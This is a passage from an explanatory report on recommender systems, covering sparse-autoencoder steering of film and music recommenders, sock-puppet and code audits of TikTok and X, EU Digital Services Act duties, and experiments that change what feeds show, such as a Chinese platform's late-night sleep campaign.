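| Ahmadov and Mansoury, films, beer and restaurants | 36 to 56 | 97.5% to 99.8% |

The experiments used different recommenders and data, so their rows are not directly comparable. But within each of the first two experiments, accuracy falls as the description gets shorter. Even thirty features are a lot for a person to take in, and with eight or nine, the loss in accuracy is about 13%.

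The training objective also matters. Spišák and colleagues raised the figure from 94% to 97% by training the autoencoder to match the direction of each list instead of its exact values. The same change badly damaged the rankings of MultVAE, another recommender they tested. Even where the loss is small, the autoencoder makes only one stage of the recommender easier to read, because the network still computes the original list and turns the rebuilt one into a ranking.

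### Turning a feature up or down

Researchers can also change recommendations by editing a feature. This is called *steering*. In the film experiment, Klenitskiy and colleagues encoded the layer's activity, set the science fiction feature to a chosen value, rebuilt the activity and put it back into the recommender. For one viewer whose recommendations were mostly action films and thrillers, a value of 2 brought in several science fiction films. At 5, which is higher than most values in real data, every recommendation was science fiction, and many were also action films or thrillers. Across all viewers, values between −2 and 2 usually reduced nDCG by less than 10%, while values beyond 5 in either direction could reduce it much more.

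Spišák and colleagues instead mix the chosen feature into the person's existing profile:

new profile = (1 − α) × old profile + α × chosen feature

The old profile is the list of features scaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the change. With α at 0.15, boosting a "love story" feature for a fan of classic Hollywood brought up *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*.

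Ahmadov and Mansoury used steering to make a recommender less biased towards popular items. They created imaginary users who chose only very popular or very obscure items and recorded which features responded differently to the two groups. They then turned down the features linked to popular items and turned up those linked to obscure items, while limiting the loss of nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, to 10%. On film data, the adjusted recommender showed 57% of all films at least five times, compared with about 48% when they applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen features.

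The comparison with random features matters because almost any disturbance might make recommendations more varied. Choosing the right features clearly helped for films and beer, but for restaurants the advantage was at most about two percentage points, and random features did slightly better at one setting.

### Why steering is not the same as understanding

Steering is stronger evidence than a correlation between a feature and a genre, because the researchers change the feature and observe what happens. This shows that the feature affects the recommendations, but not that its name is accurate or that it contains everything the recommender has learned about the subject.

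The science fiction feature illustrates the second problem. When Klenitskiy and colleagues set it to zero for a viewer whose recommendations were all science fiction, only some of those films disappeared. To remove the rest, they had to set it to −2, a value the feature can never take by itself because ReLU rules out negative numbers. The recommender evidently stored some of its information about science fiction elsewhere. An overseer who saw a zero for this feature would therefore be wrong to conclude that the recommender was not using the viewer's taste for science fiction.

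How well a feature's name fits is also a poor predictor of how well steering works. Klenitskiy and colleagues compared their autoencoder with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the genre labels to find a direction for each genre. The probe's directions matched the genres much better (an average correlation of 0.7, versus 0.44 for the autoencoder), but steering with them worked about equally well. In Spišák and colleagues' experiment, MultVAE's features responded the most selectively to viewers' tags, but steering by boosting the feature that best represented each tag failed completely because many tags shared the same features.

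Arviv and colleagues show that an edit can achieve its aim by making a recommender less accurate. They raised one genre feature in Bob Dylan's list of features, which moved him into the top thirty recommendations for people who mainly listened to metal and had shown no previous interest in him. They did the same for fans of contemporary pop and electronic music. The researchers present this as a tool for promoting artists. The edit demonstrates control over the ranking, but Dylan's music was unchanged and the experiment didn't test whether any metal fan enjoyed it. A recommender that predicted metal fans' tastes better would presumably rank him lower.

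### From film ratings to a real platform

All of these interpretation experiments, including Amazon's, used public or synthetic data. The largest dataset, a collection of song plays, covered 571,355 people. The closest thing to a production test appears in *The Future is Sparse* (2025), which reports that the recommendation company Recombee deployed a sparse autoencoder online. But the autoencoder was meant to compress lists to save memory, and the researchers judged it by how often people clicked, not by whether anyone could interpret its features.

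Films and music are also unusually easy to label because genres and tags already exist. For a feed like X's, it would be more useful to know whether the ranking model distinguishes angry replies from friendly ones. If it does, an autoencoder might find separate features for them. To name those features, researchers would need examples of both kinds of reply and would have to test whether the features still matched the same kinds of reply on new topics.

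### A market pattern that the researchers had put there

Comparable work on models that forecast prices is scarcer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to language models for financial tasks, including trading and judging the tone of news. *TSAE* (2026) develops a version for time-series forecasters. It notes that this area is underexplored and that standard autoencoders are not designed to model how data change over time.

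One study of a forecasting model shows how easily researchers can find a pattern that the model did not learn. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on about 21 years of daily data for large American companies. They used autoencoder features to identify whether the market was rising, falling or moving sideways. In an earlier version of the study, the features did this perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases found.

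The researchers then realised that three of the network's inputs overlapped with the definition of the market states. They had also trained part of the network to classify those states. When they dropped that training and tested against labels that did not overlap with the inputs, the score fell to 0.398. A simple classifier using the raw inputs scored 0.435, and features from an untrained network scored 0.364. The trained network's features were therefore no better than its raw inputs for classifying market states.

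Either advantage alone left the score at about 0.40 or below. Only the combination produced the near-perfect result, which may be why ordinary checks had missed the problem. A few features survived the new controls and correlated with outside measures of financial stress. Roy and colleagues call this a modest finding, and they withdrew all five of the study's original claims.

### Why the pattern holds

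Chen and colleagues built a system that reads charts to produce a trading signal. To learn which inputs mattered, they removed parts of the charts. Removing trading volume lowered the Sharpe ratio from 6.37 to 4.98, while removing the moving-average line made little difference.

To learn what the system represented, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on its lists of 384 numbers. They examined the 100 features most closely related to returns and kept the 30 whose typical charts shared a visible pattern. One group of features represented shares swinging widely within a range. Pushing every new chart's list away from this pattern lowered the Sharpe ratio to 2.32, while leaving out the shares that showed the pattern most strongly lowered it only to 6.24. The push affected how the system looked up all charts, including those without the pattern, so its large effect doesn't mean that most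 of the profit came from shares that swing widely.

None of this explains why returns should be higher after some charts than after others. To explain that, Chen and colleagues used economic theory and data that aren't in the charts. In the week up to the forecast, the shares that the system favoured fell 5.39% relative to those it ranked lowest, as investors sold more than they bought. Over the next 20 trading days, the favoured shares did 2.59% better than the lowest-ranked ones, and this gain did not reverse over six months. The difference in returns was also much larger for shares whose wrong prices would be costly or risky for other traders to correct. It rose from 14% a year in the easiest fifth of shares to 119% in the hardest.

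The researchers conclude that temporary selling pushes some share prices too low, and that these prices recover slowly when few traders can buy. This implies that the signal should weaken if those shares become cheaper to trade, which a firm can monitor. The evidence is observational, because nobody chose at random which shares investors would sell.

Platforms can often run an experiment to collect the data their models lack, as Spotify did when it withheld some recommendations at random. Inspecting Spotify's original recommender could not have shown what people would do without a recommendation, because the model had learned only from cases where people received one.

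## Auditing recommender systems

Spotify could withhold recommendations at random because it runs the recommender. Regulators, researchers and users can't do that, and they usually can't see the model either. They need an *audit* to find out what a recommender does, meaning a structured check of a system's behaviour or construction against stated questions or rules. Nearly all audits have worked from what a platform shows people. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 audit studies, only one of which, a study of mobile news apps, had inspected source code.

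### What each kind of audit can establish

Researchers run *sock-puppet accounts* to record what a platform shows a user with chosen traits. If two groups of accounts differ only in which videos they have watched, any difference between their feeds beyond chance comes from the viewing. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) points out that real users' activity does not confound the results, so these accounts suit questions about what a platform shows by default. For example, an audit cited by Bekavac and Mayer found a right-leaning bias in the default X timelines of new accounts around the 2024 American election, but it doesn't show what someone who has used X for ten years sees.

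Researchers can also use sock puppets to isolate the effect of one part of a platform. *Rabble-Rousers* describes an audit of Twitter's friend recommender in which some accounts built their networks with the "Who to Follow" suggestions and others built theirs without them. Comparing the two sets of networks shows what the suggestions added.

Data from real users avoid the artificiality of sock puppets. People can install a browser extension that records their feed, as Epstein and colleagues' participants did, or download their own history from a platform and donate it. Researchers can then combine the records with survey answers. But volunteers may differ from other users, and their records mix the recommender's choices with their own. Someone whose feed is full of angry posts may have sought them out. *Rabble-Rousers*, which studied Twitter before it became X, therefore presents its results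 as a description of what users experienced rather than a measurement of the algorithm's effects.

Platforms can separate the two by randomly assigning users to different versions of a feed. They can run these experiments on millions of people for years, but they also choose what to test and whether to publish the results. Some do publish unwelcome results. Twitter's own researchers, in a study that Bekavac and Mayer cite, reported that the feed amplified mainstream right-wing politics more than left-wing politics in six of the seven countries they compared. Outsiders can run experiments too, as Gauthier and colleagues did by paying people to switch feeds, but they are mostly limited to the settings a platform already offers.

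Inspecting a recommender system's code can show which mechanisms a company has built and where a harmful pattern might come from, but not how often a mechanism operates or what people end up seeing.

### A TikTok audit with 25 accounts

*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) shows how much work a sock-puppet audit takes. The researchers created 25 TikTok accounts posing as people aged 22 to 25 and assigned each a political leaning in advance. In a pilot, the accounts signaled this leaning to TikTok by passively watching a random selection of left-leaning or right-leaning election videos. In the main audit, they searched for specific channels. The researchers chose these by ranking 257 channels by follower count, examining the top 20 on each side, and pairing left-leaning channels with right-leaning ones of similar popularity. Without the pairing, a difference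 between the two groups of accounts could have reflected the channels' popularity instead of their politics.

Next, the researchers looked at the videos recommended on each account's "For You" page to check whether TikTok had detected the account's political leaning. Without this check, identical comments for both groups could have meant either that TikTok doesn't personalise comments or that it hadn't detected the accounts' politics. TikTok videos play automatically, and watching one may change the next recommendations, so the researchers collected the recommended videos in a way that didn't register as watching. They got about 60 per account because some requests failed.

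The design has several weaknesses. The accounts trained on some of the largest political channels, so their viewing was probably more uniform than that of most young people interested in politics. A list of videos collected without watching them shows the feed at one moment, not how it would change as a person reacted to it. The failed requests matter little if they were random, but they could bias the comparison if they were more common for one group.

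Other audits address different sources of error. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) notes that earlier audits of TikTok mostly used its website, and it develops a method for the phone app. In *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, researchers ran automated browsers set to Kyrgyz on machines physically in Kyrgyzstan. They used each sock puppet only once so viewing in one run could not affect the next. They also recorded the homepage, search results, autoplay and sidebar separately, which matters because a bias in one may be absent from the others.

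A more general problem with any audit is that a firm may behave differently when it knows that someone is testing it.

### How many posts an audit needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether one group of accounts sees more of some kind of content than another, and the true shares are 12% and 10%. The number of independent posts they need in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

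Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 0.12 and 0.10, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.09) / 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

Telling 11% from 10% would take about 14,700 posts per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

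Posts seen by the same account are not independent. If an account happens to get a political video early on and lingers on it, many later videos may be political too. The correction is the same as for correlated bets in trading. If each account sees m posts and any two of them have a correlation r, researchers need to multiply the number of posts by

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 60 posts per account and an illustrative correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.95, so the audit needs about 15,000 posts per group, or roughly 250 accounts. Collecting more posts from each account reduces the number of accounts needed, but never below 3,800 × 0.05 = 190 per group.

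An audit the size of the TikTok one would have 25 accounts split about evenly between two groups. At the same correlation, its 1,500 videos would carry as much information as about 380 independent ones, or 190 per group. This is enough to tell 20% from 10% with nearly 80% power, so the audit may be adequate for checking whether accounts trained on left-wing channels get more left-wing videos. But it would have only about one chance in ten of detecting 12% against 10%. Any statistically significant result would also exaggerate that two-point difference, because it would have to be at least 6.3 percentage points to reach significance.

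A finding of "no significant difference" from a small audit is therefore weak evidence that a feed treats two groups alike. A platform can detect much smaller differences. With a million users in each group and one post from each user's feed, it could distinguish a rate of 10.12% from one of 10%.

An audit with a large sample can detect a difference without showing that it matters. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* tested TikTok's "Not Interested" button, which some users believe does little. The paper cautions that a change detected after someone presses the button may still be much smaller than that person expected.

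### Reading X's code backwards

Bekavac and Mayer wanted to see how much outsiders could learn from code. They audited twitter/the-algorithm, the repository that Twitter opened in 2023 and X last updated substantially in September 2025. They left out the rewritten xai-org code described earlier, which X began to publish in January 2026, because they had already started work and X's help pages still referred to the older repository.

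The older repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. Their method, which they call a backwards walk, starts from the finished timeline and traces each decision back to whatever produced it, as someone might follow a river upstream. It has five steps:

1. List the components that X describes as live or recently changed, using its help pages and public posts.
2. Start at the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to those components.
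3. Set aside any code that the live timeline never reaches.
4. Trace every signal that a remaining component uses until its source turns up or the trail leaves the published code.
5. Classify each component by how much outsiders can inspect, and record each place where the trail stops.

The researchers used X's statements only to decide where to look, and checked every claim about the code against a single archived version. They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references, then verified the results themselves.

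Bekavac and Mayer say that the third step kept them from reporting mechanisms that X no longer runs. X rebuilt the "For You" feed around a single pipeline in 2025 but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. The leftover files refer to 36 settings that the current code doesn't define, including 17 old engagement weights and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. All 36 appear with their defaults in the version from July 2023, but without that version they would look like values that X is hiding.

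When Twitter first released its code, some readers mistakenly concluded that it was pushing down posts about Ukraine. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, showed that the relevant code belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product, not to the home timeline.

### The four classes and the thirteen dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four classes.

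| Class | What outsiders can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The discount for posts by strangers, 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| III: interface only | That the code calls a service, and what comes back | The labels that X's language model Grok attaches to posts |
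| IV: opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

A single post passes through several of these classes. One example is a reply by a paying subscriber, scored for someone who doesn't follow the writer. About 35 sources can supply such posts, and settings outside the code determine which of them run (Class II). The reply must be less than 48 hours old (Class I). A separate service runs a model called Navi, which then predicts 15 reactions (Class III). The code multiplies the predictions by weights that X sets elsewhere (Class II). Finally, it applies one discount because the reader doesn't follow the writer and another because the post is a reply. With the default values, the post keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of its score.

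A *dead end* is a place where live code depends on something that X did not publish. Bekavac and Mayer found 13, which fall into four groups.

| Group | What is missing (class) |
|---|---|
| Ranking | The Navi model (III); the alternative Phoenix model (III); the service that scores how well a post matches a reader's interests (III); the data and settings behind accounts' reputation scores (II) |
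| Grok's labels | The prompts and model that produce them (III); the definitions of the labels (IV); the identifiers of topic categories (III) |
| Lists and products kept elsewhere | The source of the evergreen list (IV); the way posts enter an index of evergreen videos (III); the source of the gold, grey and legacy verification marks (IV); the product behind the video carousel (IV) |
| Settings | The values of 30 ranking weights (II); the switches that turn Grok's labels, Phoenix and other parts on or off (II) |

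All 30 weights default to zero, so running the formula as published would give every post a score of zero.

Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that decide how X filters and ranks posts fall into the two least inspectable classes. This is true of the models and Grok's labels but slightly too sweeping, since the 48-hour filter, for example, is in Class I and the ranking weights are in Class II. The pattern arises mainly because the ranking depends on correlations stored in the trained models, while the published code only sends those models a request and receives numbers back.

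Companies have reasons to keep parts of their recommender systems private. Competitors could copy the ranking, and spammers could use exact safety thresholds to avoid detection. Outsiders cannot judge whether these reasons justify a particular omission. Using a language model makes auditing harder still. In 2023, outsiders could at least read the design of the classifiers behind Twitter's filters. In X's 2025 code, Grok can label a post as "spam" or "slop", but the repository defines neither word. Even with Grok's prompts and weights, auditors would need the labels that X stored at the time, because the model may label the same post differently on a second run.

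The move to learned models has made it harder to audit how X ranks posts from accounts with its paid checkmark. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by four when shown to their followers and by two when shown to anyone else, and anyone could read those numbers. The live 2025 code no longer contains these boosts, but the ranking model still receives the author's verification status as an input. It could have learned to raise subscribers' scores, lower them or ignore the status. To find out, an auditor would need access to the model to score matched posts with the status switched on and off.

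The backwards trace also revealed a label for a post's political inclination, with values including left, right and neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the repository that contradicts this. However, the code can record how many posts of each kind a named viewer received. The release doesn't include the systems that determine whether X has turned on this recording and what else might use the records.

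These findings are about the published code, which may differ from what X's servers were running. The Grok labels, for example, are off by default in the repository, and the live setting is unknown. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository received only two substantial updates in two and a half years.

### What the 2026 releases repair

When X published its rewritten code in January 2026, it initially withheld the ranking weights "for security reasons", although the 2023 release had included them. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, who said that outsiders had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the release "redacted" and said auditing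 with it was not really possible.

X has since filled some of these gaps. The weights released in August let outsiders check the arithmetic that turns predictions into a score. Later releases let them follow changes. For example, Mick lists five successive values for the "not interested" weight between August and early December.

The small model X released in May has two transformer layers and is a download of about 3 GB. Anyone can use it to run retrieval and ranking from beginning to end. Researchers can change one item in a reader's history and see how the predictions change, which is useful for developing tests. But the results describe the small model, not the one on X's servers. Either model could favour one party's posts even if the other didn't.

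X also released training code in August, with synthetic data and reduced configurations that run without its internal systems, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Outsiders can use this release to study how the model learns, but not to find out what the live model has learned about X's users, because a model trained on synthetic data learns the relations that were built into that data.

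*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, lists what X still withheld, including the live model's trained weights, the prompts for the system that classifies posts, some rule files and the method of building a reader's history. X also replaced several severity cutoffs with 9.99. The weights that were one of the largest gaps in the older repository are now public, but the new code lacks the trained models and the language model's judgements, which leaves gaps much like the old ones.

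These gaps leave room for strong claims that nobody can check. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that preferences for right-wing extremist content are no longer written in the source code but built into the trained model. This could be true, since a model trained on engagement may favour whatever provokes reactions, but nobody can confirm it from the code. The institute also writes that earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts. Messing's more careful reading was that Twitter's code labelled Musk's posts and tracked how they performed in its experiments, which would have been useful for boosting them but did not itself boost them.

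Outsiders also need evidence that X runs the code it publishes. In July, Musk promised to open the entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to verify that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). A convincing check would compare what users received with what the published code produces when run with the same inputs and the live model.

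Slashdot reports that X lets people who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing which labels it applied to their account or posts. Antipov adds that the first trial covers a random group of accounts at least a year old. If enough people donated their files, researchers could look for groups that X labels unusually often, though they still wouldn't know what triggers a label.

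### What European law requires

X published its code voluntarily, but the European Union's Digital Services Act requires some transparency from platforms. Most of the duties relevant to auditing apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of a recommender in plain language in the terms and conditions. This also applies to smaller platforms, except the smallest firms |
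| 34 | Assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that the service creates, such as harm to elections, public health, children or fundamental rights |
| 35 | Take reasonable measures to reduce those risks |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit of compliance at least once a year |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and qualifying researchers |

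Under Article 27, auditors can learn what a platform says it considers, but a sentence such as "we take into account how likely you are to reply" might satisfy the article without revealing how much weight any factor gets. Article 38 is useful for research because it lets auditors compare the personalised feed with one that doesn't use profiling. Articles 34 and 35 list the design of recommender systems as a source of risk. Evidence from code can therefore matter legally, since it may show that a harm came from a choice the platform made, such as a boost for paying accounts, and not only from what users posted.

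The annual audit under Article 37 gives auditors access that outside researchers rarely get. The auditors must be independent of the platform, and they issue an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The quality of that opinion depends on what they test. They can easily check that a platform offers a feed without profiling, but it is much harder to check that the platform has properly assessed the risk its feed poses to civic debate, because the Act doesn't specify how to measure that risk or what level of harm would count as failure.

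Meßmer and Degeling, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, warn that audits without concrete methods may lend a platform credibility without establishing much about it, a danger critics call "audit-washing". An auditor could confirm that a company held meetings, wrote a risk report and adopted measures, and give a positive opinion without measuring what the feed shows. Meßmer and Degeling propose starting from specific scenarios. For example, auditors could ask whether new accounts registered to 15-year-olds see more videos about extreme dieting than accounts registered to adults, rather than whether a feed harms teenagers. They would have to say in advance how large a difference matters and collect enough data to detect it. Choosing the scenarios still takes judgement, but readers of a positive opinion can see what it covers.

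### Getting the data in 2026

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Since 2023, Article 40(12) has entitled qualifying researchers to publicly accessible data. Article 40(4) covers non-public data and requires vetting. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) reports that the detailed rules for Article 40(4) arrived in July 2025 and the request portal opened that October. The first decisions were due in late February 2026, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025).

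Access to public data has been uneven. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), Bluesky offers an open interface, TikTok requires an application, and X charges for data except in cases the Act covers. Platforms have delayed or refused many requests. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) explains that some justify refusals by reading the Act narrowly, arguing that a project doesn't exclusively study systemic risks in the EU. Researchers who get access may receive data that differs from what users see, because platforms decide which formats, account types and historical records to include. A study could therefore miss a pattern because the platform left out the posts that show it.

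In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, which concerned researchers' access to data, the design of the paid checkmark, and the advertising archive.

Non-public data is also difficult to obtain. Applicants must disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, explain how they will protect the data, and justify their work under European privacy law, which takes time. *Research Opportunities and Challenges* describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants but need grants to afford the long application. The rules also don't settle which kinds of data a platform must provide, and requests must be necessary and proportionate. *Puppets or partners?* points out that researchers without inside knowledge may not know enough to specify what they need.

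A code audit can help with this last problem, even when it can't determine what a recommender does. The Act doesn't mention source code, but nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it. After tracing the paid checkmark to the ranking model, Bekavac and Mayer could specify the evidence to request: scores for matched posts with verification switched on and off, and the history of X's experiments with settings that depend on a viewer's subscription. A regulator can assess this request much more easily than a general demand to see the algorithm.

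## Changing what a recommender does

Suppose an audit finds that a feed shows 15-year-olds far more videos about extreme dieting than it shows adults. The platform, its users or a regulator can intervene at several points between the pool of posts and the screen. After any change, the recommender keeps training on what people do, so the long-term effect may differ from the initial one.

### Where people can intervene

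| Point of control | What changes | Who can change it | How the learned part may respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and weights | Which predicted reactions count, and how much | The platform | Predictions stay the same at first, then shift as readers react to different posts |
| Training data | Which past reactions the model learns from | The platform | The model may recover the missing information from related signals |
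| Filters | Which posts can appear at all | The platform, and readers who mute words or block accounts | Similar posts that the filter misses may fill the gaps |
| Re-ranking | The order of posts after scoring | The platform, or outsiders with a browser extension | Later training uses reactions to the new order |
| User controls | The signals or settings for one person | Readers, and sometimes their parents | The model may apply a signal too narrowly |
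| A feed without profiling | Personal data stops affecting the ranking | Readers, where the platform offers the choice | The model loses its direct influence, but the accounts it led people to follow remain |

Weights are the easiest part to change. In the earlier comparison between a holiday photograph and a provocative political post, the political post won because X gave a predicted reply a weight of 5. With a weight of 2, the photograph would win, scoring 0.0466 to the political post's 0.0248. The model's predictions would stay the same until it was retrained, but people who post might adapt sooner. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how creators move towards formats that get high engagement. Some would presumably stop trying to get replies and try instead to get people to copy links to their posts, which had a weight of 20 in August.

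Filtering out dieting videos doesn't change the model's estimate of what a teenager will watch, so the recommender may fill the gaps with the most similar videos that the filter misses, such as ones about punishing exercise routines. The system also collects no new reactions to the filtered videos, so if the platform lifts the filter a year later, the old estimate may remain. Removing training data can also fail. If engineers leave out everything people watch after midnight, the model may infer much the same tastes from what they watch during the day.

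De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a one-off correction may not last, because the feedback that caused the problem continues. They prefer to add the goal to the system's objective, so that the system balances it against engagement over time. This is easier for goals a platform can measure, such as small creators' exposure, than for a reader's well-being, which platforms don't record.

### A sleep campaign that kept people up

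From 29 April to 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to discourage late-night viewing. Luo and colleagues describe how 28 celebrities recorded clips, generally under thirty seconds long, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus b to the scores of the reminder clips for these users:

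score = f(user, video, context) + b

The bonus made a clip more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. Once a person had received one reminder, the platform switched off the bonus for them. The campaign therefore directly changed at most one video per person, on a platform where the average user receives about 400 a day.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the campaign group with 100,000 others. In the campaign group, 18.5% received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. During the campaign, the campaign group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use was 2.18% higher, which is a little over two minutes a day for someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours on the app. These averages include the large majority who never received a reminder. For people who received one only because of the campaign, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% and total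 use by 13.5%.

Late-night use stayed about 3.6% to 6.9% higher over the eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect. These weekly estimates of total use are uncertain, because each is only 1.7 to 2.1 standard errors from zero, while the late-night estimates are much more certain.

Two checks suggest that the campaign worked through the feed. People who didn't open the app at night during the campaign used it about equally in both groups. Time spent on live streams, which the bonus didn't affect, did not change either.

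### Did the recommender learn from the campaign?

Luo and colleagues think it did. Like the feed that never showed its reader chess, this platform may have shown some people too few celebrity videos for them to discover that they liked them. The campaign showed them one, and their reactions became training data. The researchers call this forced exploration.

Their model explains why ordinary use might not have corrected the mistake. Let m be the system's estimate of a person's taste for celebrity videos, θ the true taste, and ω the weight that new data receive. The system changes its recommendations only if

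ω × |θ − m| > Δ

where Δ is a threshold that reflects the cost of revising them. Suppose m is 0.2, θ is 0.6 and Δ is 0.1. Ordinary use contains little information about celebrity videos, so ω might be 0.1. The estimate would then move by only 0.04, and the feed would stay as it was. If reactions to the campaign raise ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the feed changes, even though the bonus has ended.

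The campaign did change the mix of recommendations. It raised the share for games from 3.92% in the comparison group to roughly 4.07%, a relative increase of about 3.9%, both during the campaign and over the following eight weeks. Anime, astrology and sport also gained share, while cars, farming and books lost it. Across 38 categories, the largest gains tended to be in those the recommender had often shown to fans of celebrity videos before the campaign.

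Luo and colleagues argue that if the clips had merely been a novelty, or had persuaded people that staying up was fun, the effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the clips themselves. Advertising is harder to rule out, because an advertisement can have lasting effects and raise interest in related things. To test for it, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share played

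The share of videos played rose in almost every category, with no clear relation to celebrity content (p = 0.23), while the changes in recommendations were related to it (p < 0.001). If the clips had worked only as an advertisement for celebrities, the share played should have risen mainly in related categories. The researchers infer that the system also became better at choosing videos within each category. They can't rule out that the clips made people fonder of the platform as a whole, but live-stream viewing did not change, which counts against that explanation.

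The evidence that use rose is much stronger than the evidence for this mechanism. Luo and colleagues argue that one clip is very little advertising to have such a large effect, but it is also very little data for a recommender to learn from. Their theory predicts the biggest change for people who had been receiving a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant. Recommendations of games also grew more than recommendations of celebrity videos.

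Time of day might also explain part of the shift. The platform's scores depend on it, so feeds after midnight may contain more games and anime. People who stayed up later would then receive more of both, even if the system had learned nothing new about their tastes. The platform could test the learning explanation by repeating the campaign and leaving the reactions of a random half of the users out of the training data.

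Whatever the mechanism, a company that checked only whether its reminders reached people would have judged the campaign a success. The study measured use rather than sleep or well-being, and it covers one kind of campaign on one platform, but it is a good reason to keep measuring after an intervention ends.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

Re-ranking can also affect how people feel about each other. The ten-day experiment on X that *Science* published in 2025 moved hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds, which shifted their feelings towards the other party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers used a language model to identify the posts and a browser extension to move them, so they didn't need X's cooperation. Judging by reposts and favourites, the change reduced engagement on X only slightly.

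Ten days is too short to show whether the warmer feelings last. The extension also reached only a tiny fraction of X's users, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if X made the same change for everyone. X's ranking model would then train on their reactions for months, and writers could adapt.

Recommenders could also rank posts by the values people say they hold. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that does this, according to Stanford HAI. Milli and colleagues similarly re-sorted Twitter posts by what users said they wanted to see. The re-sorted posts contained less anger and less hostility to the other side, but the change may have strengthened echo chambers.

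Ranking by approval across opposing groups, often called *bridging*, aims to avoid that problem. Suppose 60% of left-leaning readers and 2% of right-leaning readers approve of one post, while 25% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 31% against 25%. Ranking each post by its approval in the group that likes it less would put the second post first, with 25% against 2%. X applies a similar principle to Community Notes, the reader-written notes that add context to posts. It shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. But a whole feed ranked this way might be bland, and it could bury a minority's justified complaint because the majority dislikes it.

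Short tests can exaggerate how much such changes reduce engagement. If YouTube had stopped its test on "trashy" videos after three weeks, it would have recorded only the early loss of watch time and missed the later gain.

### Controls that people have to find

User controls let people correct a feed without waiting for the platform, but their effect depends on how the system uses the signal. *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (Loupia, 2026) reports that TikTok can keep recommending videos about weight loss after someone presses "Not interested" on one. The person may have meant to reject the whole subject, while the system may have lowered its estimate only for very similar videos.

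Most people also never use such controls. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, cites internal Meta data showing that fewer than 2% of users adopted some safety tools and that parents supervised fewer than 1% of young American users' accounts. If 2% of teenagers turn on a tool that removes every harmful video from their feeds, and their exposure was average before, total exposure among teenagers falls by 2%. A measure that halves every teenager's exposure by default would reduce the total by 50%.

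Adoption can be higher when a choice is prominent. For example, about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were already using the chronological feed, though people who join a paid study may not be typical.

Earlier experiments, including the 2023 studies of Facebook and Instagram, mainly tested chronological feeds. Luo and colleagues put the drop in use and engagement at 20% to 50% in a group of studies that covers both chronological feeds and leaving Facebook altogether. A platform that expects a loss of that size has little reason to make a chronological feed the default.

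### What the European Commission wants changed

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks. In 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against these platforms, began using this requirement to challenge the basic design of feeds.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026), the European Commission objects to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission thinks TikTok failed to assess the risks properly and disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

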